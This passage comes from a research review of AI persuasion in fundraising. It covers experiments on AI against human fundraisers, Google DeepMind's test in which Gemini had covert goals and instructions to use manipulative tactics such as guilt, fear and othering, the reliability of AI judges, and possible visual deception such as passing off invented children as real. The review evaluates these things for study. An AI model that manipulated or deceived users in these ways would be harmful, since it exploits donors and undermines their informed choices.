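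This is a serious problem for any test that records only opinions or ratings. The strategy that changed opinions least raised support for the petitions by just 0.02 standard deviations, so it would have seemed harmless in a safety test that measured only opinions. But it raised signing by at least 16 points, as did every other strategy.

The correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. By a standard approximation, their 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The strategies also produced such similar rises in signing that chance could have changed their ranking. The results suggest that opinions are an unreliable substitute for behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

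One plausible reason for the gap is that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition still has no reason to sign, while a supporter may need only some encouragement. People who see charity appeals are probably more like the supporters, because almost everyone already thinks that hungry children should eat. A picture could therefore raise donations without changing any opinion. This seems to have happened in Lindauer and colleagues' study, where the photograph group gave more but did not report more sympathy.

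In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. Participants found the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advice (*d* = 0.91), but they didn't give more after hearing it. Average gifts were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. With roughly 140 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about £8.

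The AI in that experiment was asked to advise people, not to raise money, and it mostly went along with what they already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it recommended an amount to donate, the average was £36.70, although it had given the whole £97 to charity all 20 times the researchers asked it to decide for itself. Asking the model for its own decision would therefore have been a poor way to predict how it would influence a user.

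Research on AI persuasion often mixes these kinds of evidence. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies whose outcomes included changes in attitude, intentions to act, compliance with a request and ratings of how effective a message seemed. It used intentions or compliance where a study had measured them, and ratings otherwise. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish how persuasive people find a chatbot from how much they change their minds.

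### Raising money for Save the Children

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of an AI fundraiser. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers. People chatted by text with the AI or a canvasser, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

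Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 points. The study had 2,888 participants, but only 341 were in the control group, so the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 points. The AI's lead of 14.7 points is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors also gave larger shares of their bonus.

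The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. It showed no picture, and the prompt did not ask it to describe a suffering child. The AI already persuaded people to give an extra fifth of their bonus, so an image that raised donations to an ordinary appeal by a few pence might add little to its effect.

The comparison probably understates what the canvassers can do in their usual work, because they normally talk to people but here had to type, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. In the same paper's earlier experiments on political opinions, AI models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had trained against it. They did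 not test this with donations, but speed may well explain part of the AI's lead there too.

People also had very little at stake. The money was real, but giving away 21p of a bonus that arrived minutes earlier is much easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 points more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. So most of the AI's original lead had disappeared, though a small part could have remained.

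The effects on political opinions faded almost as thoroughly. Among 2,782 people who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The fading of a persuasive effect matters less for donations than for opinions. A voter who returns to their old view by election day votes as they would have anyway, but a charity or a fraudster keeps the money whether or not the donor would give again. The follow-up suggests that one conversation doesn't turn people into lasting supporters, but it gives no information about people who talk to the same AI every week. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

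### Written appeals without a conversation

Much charity fundraising consists of a single message that nobody replies to. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, compared short social media posts written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with posts written by people. Each participant saw six posts on one page, each for a different real cancer charity, and could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. Participants did not know who had written each post.

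In the first experiment, with 658 Americans, the human writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. Each AI post received 14.2% of the bonus on average, and each human post received 12.7%. In the second experiment, with 642 people, the human writers were ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes. Each AI post received 13.3% on average, and each human post received 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant, but they amount to less than a third of a cent per post.

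The design also limits what a charity can conclude from the result. Because the bonus was fixed, money given to one post could not go to another. The AI posts won a larger share of the money, but the experiments had no group that saw no appeal, so they can't show whether the AI posts increased the total. Also, none of the human writers was a professional fundraiser.

The AI posts used more positive and more moral language than the human ones. They also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and were harder to read. The emotional language may have given the AI posts their advantage, but the other differences could also have helped, or people may simply have preferred the more polished writing. The AI posts did not use significantly more negative language, so their advantage probably didn't come from describing suffering more darkly.

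Caffier and colleagues also tested posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. Tailored posts did no better than general ones in the first experiment, but they did in the second (13.7% of the bonus against 11.1%). In both experiments, posts tailored to the reader did better than posts tailored to a different kind of person. A test of whether an AI gains anything by choosing a picture for each viewer should therefore include an untailored picture. Comparing a well-matched picture only with a badly matched one would count the harm done by the bad match as a benefit of the good one.

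People who rated a post as more persuasive tended to give more to its charity, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38. The petition study found near-zero correlations, but it compared whole strategies rather than individual reactions, so the two results are compatible. Someone who already cares about a charity may rate its post as persuasive and give it money even if the post didn't influence them.

### An AI that speaks as the victim

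An AI can also write as if it were the person in need. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking* describes three experiments by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues at Renmin University of China, in which an appeal came from either an AI or a human fundraiser and told the victim's story in either the first person ("I lost my home in the flood") or the third. The AI appeals were always identified as AI. In the first experiment, 345 people read about a fictional girl with a serious illness and chose how many of 100 tokens to give her, which the researchers later converted into money. The average gifts were:

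| Fundraiser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human | 50.2 | 74.7 |

An AI that said "I" raised 25 tokens more than one that told the story in the third person, although Talhelm had expected the "I" to seem strange. Human fundraisers did better in the third person. The best AI version did not beat the best human one, since the difference between 69.8 and 74.7 is small enough to be due to chance. The result therefore offers little evidence that AI is a better fundraiser overall.

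The other two experiments, with 355 and 663 people, used appeals for a student who had lost her parents and for the victims of a disaster. The pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group instead of a named person. The paper behind the article, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers*, draws on narrative transportation theory, which holds that people are more easily influenced by a story when absorbed in it. The researchers found that sympathy for the victim, rather than the fundraiser's credibility, accounted for the differences in giving. But as in earlier studies of sympathy, they measured this feeling and did not vary it directly.

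The 25-token gap is surprisingly large, at about *d* = 1.0 if the four groups were equal in size. That is bigger than the original Rokia result, which later researchers failed to reproduce. Finding the pattern in three samples makes it more credible, but it needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

If the result holds up, labelling an appeal as AI-written may not be enough to prevent deception. Chicago Booth reports that labelled AI appeals did better than AI appeals designed to pass as human, and that people suspected human fundraisers of more manipulative intent than AI ones, even when the appeal was identical. But readers can't learn from an "AI" label whether the sick girl exists. They may assume that the AI is passing on a real child's words, and so be deceived about the fact that matters most to their decision. Combining this voice with a generated face, as the UN's avatar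 Amina does, might make the speaker seem more real, or it might make the "I" seem as strange as Talhelm first expected. The experiments used only text, so they can't show which effect it would have.

### Whether information matters more than emotion

Several large studies suggest that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. In *How do AI models persuade*, from the UK AI Security Institute, 19 models discussed more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 people. According to the technology news site DIGIT, telling the models to emphasise facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a study of elections in three countries, also found that models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated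 psychological techniques.

Strong evidence links persuasion on political opinions to the number of checkable claims in a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and lay persuaders, that number explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the version slowed to human speed made about 12. If persuasion always depended on such claims alone, emotional pictures would be a minor worry.

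In the petition study, the versions of the AI that people said taught them the most also changed their opinions the most (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but they did not get more signatures (a correlation of −0.15). Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment. Facts about an issue may convince someone that a petition is right without giving them a reason to sign it today.

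The Save the Children AI raised a lot of money while relying on facts about what a donation would achieve, rather than how bad child poverty is. But the researchers gave it only this one strategy, so an emotional appeal might have done as well or better. People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions. They rated it higher on everything else too, so perhaps they just liked the conversation. However, it is also hard to hear what a small gift does for a child and feel nothing, so an AI told to use facts can still stir emotion.

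Few studies directly compare emotional and factual appeals for donations. In Genç and colleagues' text-only follow-up to the Alex study, half of the chatbots used personal stories and expressions of grief or joy, and the other half used statistics and research. Participants saw the factual chatbots as more competent and less risky, but the amounts raised did not differ significantly between the two styles. With about 180 people per style, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.30 or more.

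PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research suggesting that outrage helps petitions spread but doesn't always lead people to sign them. The emotional AI in the petition study did get signatures, perhaps because it chatted with people one-on-one for several minutes and gave them a petition to sign at the end.

Even when persuasion comes mostly from information, it isn't necessarily rational. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as closely associated with changes of opinion as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. DIGIT reports that prompting models for more information also made them less accurate.

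None of these studies compared facts with images. The voter study's effects were larger than those usually found for video adverts, and Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But a six-minute conversation differs from an advert in length, content and whether the viewer can answer back, so we can learn almost nothing about pictures from this comparison. All of these experiments, like those comparing video with text, paid people for their attention. The petition researchers suspect that getting people to engage at all is the main obstacle outside a survey, and a picture might help with that.

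## Google DeepMind's test of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how much an AI influenced people and how often it used manipulative tactics to do so. The experiments on petitions and charity bonuses measured only the influence. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. About two thirds of participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which communicated only in text.

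### How the studies worked

Each study covered one topic in one country. Participants in the policy studies considered a national issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Those in the finance studies divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one. Those in the health studies chose between two invented supplements, one more powerful and the other with fewer known risks.

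Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as turning the person against facial recognition, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The second group's model also had a covert goal, but its instructions didn't mention those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Chats in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The control group turned over information cards on the screen instead of chatting with the AI.

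The cards were one-sided too. Someone in the control group might read six arguments against facial recognition and none in favour. The comparison therefore measures how much more persuasive a chat is than one-sided cards, and leaves out any effect the cards had on their own. In the petition and Save the Children experiments, the control groups chatted about something unrelated, so the effect sizes aren't comparable with those in this test.

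Afterwards, everyone gave their view again. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if the person started out neutral or on the side that the AI or cards argued for, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if the person started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint. These rules can produce odd results. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 does not. A belief at 96 only has to rise two points to count as strengthened, while a belief at 52 has to rise 24.

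Participants in the policy studies could then sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US, £3 in the UK and ₹180 in India) to a campaigning non-profit. The researchers had invented the non-profits and didn't let anyone leave the browser window to look them up. In the finance studies, participants could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on their chosen investment. In the health studies, participants could ask for advice or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

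People were always offered a petition and a non-profit that matched their final view, but a signature or donation counted only if it matched the goal of the AI or cards. The count could therefore rise even if the AI made nobody more willing to act. Suppose 40% of people will sign any petition they agree with. If the AI increases the share of people on its side from 50% to 60%, the share who sign its petition rises from 20% to 24%. Changes in opinion and in signing were almost unrelated in the earlier petition experiments, but this design partly links them.

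### Results by topic

These percentages are worked out from the study's counts:

| Topic and outcome | AI told to use tactics | AI with only a covert goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
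| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for advice | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for advice | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, both versions of the AI did significantly better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting signatures. In finance, both did better at changing beliefs and getting people to invest. In health, the AI's only significant advantage over the cards was that the version told to use tactics flipped more beliefs. The version with only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs about supplements than the cards did.

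Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs in finance is 4.76, but people who talked to the AI that was told to use tactics were about 2.9 times as likely to have a strengthened belief as people who read the cards.

The donation result is the closest to a charity appeal, but it isn't statistically significant for either version of the AI. The two AI groups combined differ from the cards group by 2.6 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.9 before correcting for the number of tests, so a small effect is quite possible. The analysis also counted only whether people gave something, so it would not detect an appeal that persuaded people who would have donated anyway to give more.

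The AI was least effective on health when compared with the cards, as King reported in announcing the study, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They strengthened 58% of beliefs, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have worked well because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Among people who talked to the AI that was told to use tactics, more changed their beliefs about supplements than about policy, by either measure. The apparent ranking of topics may therefore reflect the quality of each set of cards as much as the AI's effectiveness.

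The AI may still have been worse at discussing health. People rated it as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on that topic, possibly because Gemini's safety training made it cautious.

### Differences between countries

Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a statistically significant difference. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of 12 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to take the offered actions on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

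Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another. This caution is sensible, but these comparisons don't establish it, because they combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards. Suppose 50% of Indians and 30% of Britons sign a petition after reading the cards, and talking to the AI raises both figures by six points. The countries would differ by 20 points even though the AI had the same effect in each. To find out whether manipulation works differently in India, researchers would have to measure the difference between the AI group and the card group in each country, then compare those differences. The policy issues also varied. For example, Indian participants considered farm subsidies, while some British participants considered high-speed rail.

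### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge, a language model that they gave instructions and a few examples. It checked every reply from Gemini in the policy studies for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or vilifying another group ("othering and maligning")
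- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception

The judge found at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

These are shares of replies, so the share of conversations with at least one tactic must have been higher. If every conversation had five replies and tactics appeared independently in each, a rate of 8.8% would mean that about 37% of conversations contained a tactic, and a rate of 30.3% would mean about 84% did. The true shares could be lower if tactics clustered in certain conversations, or higher because some conversations had more than five replies.

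The 8.8% rate comes from conversations in which the model was secretly trying to persuade people, so it does not describe ordinary use either. The researchers also simulated conversations with a second AI playing the participant. When they asked Gemini only to help the participant decide, the judge found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies. The rate was 22.3% when Gemini had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was told to use the tactics. The last two rates are more than double those with real people, so tests with simulated users may be a poor guide to how often real users encounter manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), which tested 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios, also used simulated users.

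The AI judge was much better at easy cases than difficult ones. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by experts. The researchers also tested it on replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, many of them borderline, and it agreed with ordinary people's labels on only 57.3% of these. On a small sample of these replies, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with ordinary people was slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned something closer to expert judgement, but its agreement with the experts was still very low.

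Errors like these matter most when manipulation is rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of clean replies, those errors would account for about a third of the 8.8% but less than a tenth of the 30.3%. The large difference between the two versions of the AI is therefore more reliable than either rate alone.

Participants' ratings would not have revealed this difference. On policy, they rated the AI told to use tactics 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other 4.25, though they found the first slightly less balanced (3.50 against 3.70).

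### Why fear and guilt went with less belief change

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained othering or attempts to cast doubt on the information around the person, and less likely to in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. No tactic was significantly correlated with what people did afterwards.

The link between guilt and less belief change doesn't show that guilt backfires, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to receive it. The model could choose when to use guilt. If it did so mainly when someone was already resisting, guilt would be associated with less belief change even if it had no effect. Guilt may still backfire, as earlier research found that sad faces in charity adverts made people suspicious.

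Suppose 1,000 people talk to the AI, half of them open to persuasion and half resistant. The AI changes the minds of 60% of the open people and 20% of the resistant ones, whether or not it uses guilt, but it tries guilt on 10% of the open people and 40% of the resistant ones. The results would be:

| | Open people | Resistant people | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt used | 50 | 200 | 70 of 250 (28%) |
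| No guilt used | 450 | 300 | 330 of 750 (44%) |

Guilt appears to reduce persuasion by 16 points even though it had no effect. If it had raised each recipient's chance of changing their mind by five points, recipients would still have changed their minds less often than the others (33% against 44%). The same problem could make othering look more effective than it is, if the model used it mostly with people who already disliked the group being blamed.

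The researchers could learn more from their existing transcripts by checking whether the AI's appeals to guilt usually came after a person objected. A better test would randomly assign people to two groups, allow the AI to appeal to guilt in only one, and compare everyone in both groups, including people on whom the AI never used the tactic.

The study randomly assigned people to one of the two versions of the AI, so comparing the versions gives better evidence about whether the tactics work. On policy, instructing the AI to use the tactics more than tripled how often it used them, but made no significant difference to beliefs, signatures or donations. By a rough calculation, the instructions could still have increased the share of people whose beliefs flipped by up to about ten percentage points, and the share who signed by up to five or six.

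In finance and health, however, the AI told to use manipulative tactics strengthened significantly more beliefs, and in health it also flipped significantly more. The judge counted tactics only in the policy studies, so it's unclear whether the tactics caused this. The AI's conversations about supplements may just have been livelier, and participants did rate it as somewhat more engaging. The study is good evidence that counting tactics can't replace measuring their effects, but it doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective.

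### What the metrics would need before they could score a picture

Akbulut and colleagues suggest audio and video, among other subjects, for future research. King wrote in March 2026 that Google DeepMind would next investigate "audio, video, and image inputs", but the company does not appear to have published results on them since. "Inputs" could mean images that a user gives the model, such as a photograph that reveals the user's age, rather than pictures that the model shows to the user.

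The study's materials are public, so other researchers could add pictures. They would have to change each metric, starting with the measures of belief. Measuring whether beliefs were strengthened or flipped suits questions on which people disagree, but few people disagree with a famine appeal. It would be more useful to ask separately whether people believe that the child exists, that hunger is getting worse and that the charity can help, because a picture might change one of these beliefs and not the others. Recording the full change on the 0 to 100 scale would also avoid the odd results near the midpoint.

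Researchers need to record how much people donate and offer everyone the same charity, whatever they end up believing. Text cards would also no longer be enough as a control, because researchers couldn't tell whether the chat or the pictures had increased donations. To measure the added effect of an emotional picture, they would need a second chat group that sees a neutral one.

Measuring propensity would take the most work, because the definitions of the eight tactics were written for words. Some tactics have obvious visual versions. A countdown clock on a child's photograph can create false urgency, a crowd of smiling donors can pressure people to conform, and a picture of a flood far worse than the real one can exaggerate a danger. A child looking straight at the viewer beside an empty bowl might make someone feel guilty, but it is hard to say when that becomes manipulation.

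A list of visual tactics would also need to cover ways to mislead with a picture without making an explicit claim. These could include presenting an invented person as real, making a real child look thinner, cropping out nearby aid workers, and choosing an unrepresentative photograph. A judge often can't detect these tactics from the picture alone, so it would need to see the caption and know where the picture came from. To spot an unrepresentative choice, it would also need to see the photographs the model rejected.

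The measured rate of manipulation also depends on what is counted. Suppose a model shows one deceptive picture at the start of a chat and then sends nine honest replies. Counting by reply gives 10%, but the picture may have stayed on the screen throughout. Instead of adding pictures and sentences together, a researcher could report the share of pictures that use a manipulative tactic and the share of people who saw such a picture.

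### Company thresholds and model reports

Google treats manipulation as one of the severe risks it checks before releasing a new frontier model. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for it that September. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

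This threshold would exclude many manipulative pictures. It covers influence "over the course of interactions with the model", so a conversation in which Gemini shows someone a picture of a fake child could count, but a poster that a fraudster makes with Gemini and puts online probably would not. Akbulut and colleagues likewise left out the use of AI to produce manipulative content for other campaigns. Adding images to their chats would still not test the simplest kind of fake appeal.

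Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the threshold. The test involved 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to an AI and 189 saw cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Google concluded that the model was not near the level that would trigger an alert, although the report's section on manipulation doesn't give a figure for that level.

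The comparison between the two models was not very sensitive. If about half of the 421 people talked to each model, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, for an outcome seen in half of people. A new model could be noticeably more persuasive than the last one and the test could still show "no significant uplift".

This test also used text chats, although Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the Gemini 3 series as "natively multimodal". Google's newer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. None of the chapter's headings mentions images, audio or video, though a test could use them without having its own heading. *CogManip* leaves visual cues and tone of voice to future work. No major AI company appears to have published a test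 of whether its model can manipulate people with pictures.

Other developers treat the subject differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to its rules on how people may use its models and how the models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Rules like these are meant to reduce how often a model manipulates people, but they don't measure how well it could do so if someone got around them.

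In an outside test, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked the companies' models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

In Google's own, more reassuring report on the same model, outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics including radicalisation and found few overtly harmful responses. The two results may be compatible, since a test that counts every attempt to persuade will flag more responses than one that counts only overtly harmful ones. All of these companies have since released newer models, so the comparison may no longer hold. The comparison also measured whether models tried to persuade, not whether they would have changed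 anyone's mind.

### EU rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans uses of AI that work below a person's awareness, use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerable people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

This condition makes it hard to say how the ban applies to a charity picture. A generated photograph that a fundraiser passes off as a real child is deceptive, but someone who loses ten dollars to it is unlikely to have suffered significant harm. The article also covers harm to groups, so a fraud that took ten million dollars from a million donors might meet the condition, but a deceptive appeal for a competent charity probably wouldn't.

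The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose models, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. It lists manipulation among the large-scale risks that makers of the most advanced models agree to assess. Measuring efficacy therefore fits the EU rules more closely than counting tactics does.

Even so, an experiment can't directly test for the harm the law describes, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to participants. Akbulut and colleagues used small losses, such as part of a $3 bonus, as a stand-in. A regulator would therefore still have to judge how far the results apply to larger sums.

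## Models as judges of persuasive images

Testing pictures on people is slow and expensive, and it can mean showing distressing material to thousands of participants. If an AI model could predict how viewers would respond, a developer could check thousands of pictures overnight without upsetting anyone. This task differs from that of the AI judge in Google DeepMind's test, which only had to spot manipulative tactics in text.

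### A dataset of rated pictures

A model that judges persuasive images needs human responses to learn from. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) published 28,454 pictures with ratings for this purpose in *PVP* (Personalized Visual Persuasion). They began with 596 messages written by GPT-4o, each asking for an everyday behaviour, such as "Fasten your seatbelt". The messages covered 20 topics based on the work of US government departments and agencies.

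The pictures used nine persuasion strategies. Eight showed either the good or the bad side of one of four things: how others would see the viewer, what the viewer would feel, what other people would feel, and practical consequences. The ninth was to suggest that everyone else is doing it. GPT-4o wrote three specific reasons for each strategy, and the researchers got one picture for each reason from the image generator DALL·E and another from Google's image search. That made 54 pictures per message. The researchers discarded about six of these, mostly because the picture didn't convey its reason. They also removed violent and offensive pictures, so the dataset may contain few pictures as distressing as those in a famine appeal.

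A Korean survey company recruited 2,521 people to rate the pictures. Those given the seatbelt message had to imagine that they didn't usually wear a seatbelt, then rate from 0 to 10 how much each picture made them want to wear one. They also filled in questionnaires about their personality, values and moral views, and said whether they already followed the message's advice.

Each person rated the pictures for only one message, so each message had only about four raters. This makes some of the published comparisons fragile. Pictures for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, and pictures for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. Kim and colleagues suggest that people respond better to behaviours that are easy and clearly necessary. But perhaps the squats simply went to four people who gave low scores to everything. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About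 Visual Persuasion?*, reanalysed the ratings and found that individual people's averages ran from 0.02 to 10. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models.)

The raters hardly agreed about individual pictures either. Kim and colleagues report an average agreement of −0.03, where 0 is the level expected by chance. That measure counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, but grouping the scores into low, middle and high didn't improve agreement. Lee and colleagues used a different measure and got 0.15, which is still low.

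### Training a judge on the ratings

Kim and colleagues used the ratings to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict each viewer's score for a picture. The model received the message, the viewer's values and GPT-4o's description of the picture, but not the picture itself. The table compares it with models that were not trained on the ratings. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

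| Judge | What it received | Correlation with viewers' scores | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Picture | 0.19 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | Description | 0.16 | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Picture | 0.13 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Description | 0.15 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | Description | 0.07 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | Description | 0.25 | 3.40 |

The small trained model did better than GPT-4o, but its correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. GPT-4o's typical error was larger than that of the untrained Llama, which mostly produced random numbers.

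No judge could predict these scores well from the picture alone. If two people's scores for the same picture correlate at about 0.15, even a perfect judge of pictures could reach a correlation of only about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) with one person's score. Knowing more about the viewer should help, but adding the viewer's values raised the trained model's correlation only from 0.23 to 0.25. This is weak support for the idea that an AI could gain much by tailoring pictures to people's values.

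Kim and colleagues then used the trained judge to score models that wrote descriptions of pictures to suit a particular viewer. A version of Llama 3 8B trained on pictures with scores above 8 averaged 4.77, ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 4.59 and GPT-4o at 4.45. The lead over GPT-4o is only about 0.13 standard deviations. The Llama model was also built on the same model as the judge and trained on ratings from the same dataset, so it may just have learned to write descriptions that this judge scores highly. No human viewers rated the results.

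### How often the judges are wrong

*PVP* asked the judges to predict individual scores, which is hard when people disagree. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, gave them an easier task. They kept only the 562 pictures that all four raters had scored from 0 to 2 or all four had scored from 8 to 10, about 2% of the dataset. Four models then had to say whether each picture was persuasive for its message. These results are worked out from the published percentages:

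| Model | Correct overall | Persuasive pictures recognised (of 178) | Unpersuasive pictures called persuasive (of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 176 | 169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.1% | 173 | 219 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.9% | 158 | 183 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.0% | 160 | 235 |

A judge that called every picture unpersuasive would be right 68.3% of the time, more often than three of the four models and nearly as often as GPT-5, but it would never find a persuasive picture. The models called far too many pictures persuasive. Newly recruited people matched the original labels about 78% of the time, so the labels aren't perfect, but people did better than GPT-5.

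Park and Kim looked for image features associated with the false alarms. Models were more likely to overrate a picture if it showed the main object in the message, such as a knife for "Be careful when using a knife". They also tended to overrate pictures with people in them, although the presence of people had no clear relation to the human ratings. Human raters tended to give lower ratings to pictures with visible text, but the models did not.

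This could be a serious problem for charity pictures. A famine appeal nearly always shows a person and something related to food, so a judge with these habits might rate both the crying child and the neutral child as persuasive and miss the difference between them.

Telling the models to treat people in a picture as neutral, unless the people clearly made it more persuasive, helped a little, cutting the false alarm rate by about nine percentage points on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 68% but lowered Gemma's from 64% to 51%.

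### One picture from start to finish

Lee and colleagues give an example of how such an error happens. The message is "Make coffee at home", and the picture shows a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine. Four people scored it 4, 9, 5 and 3.

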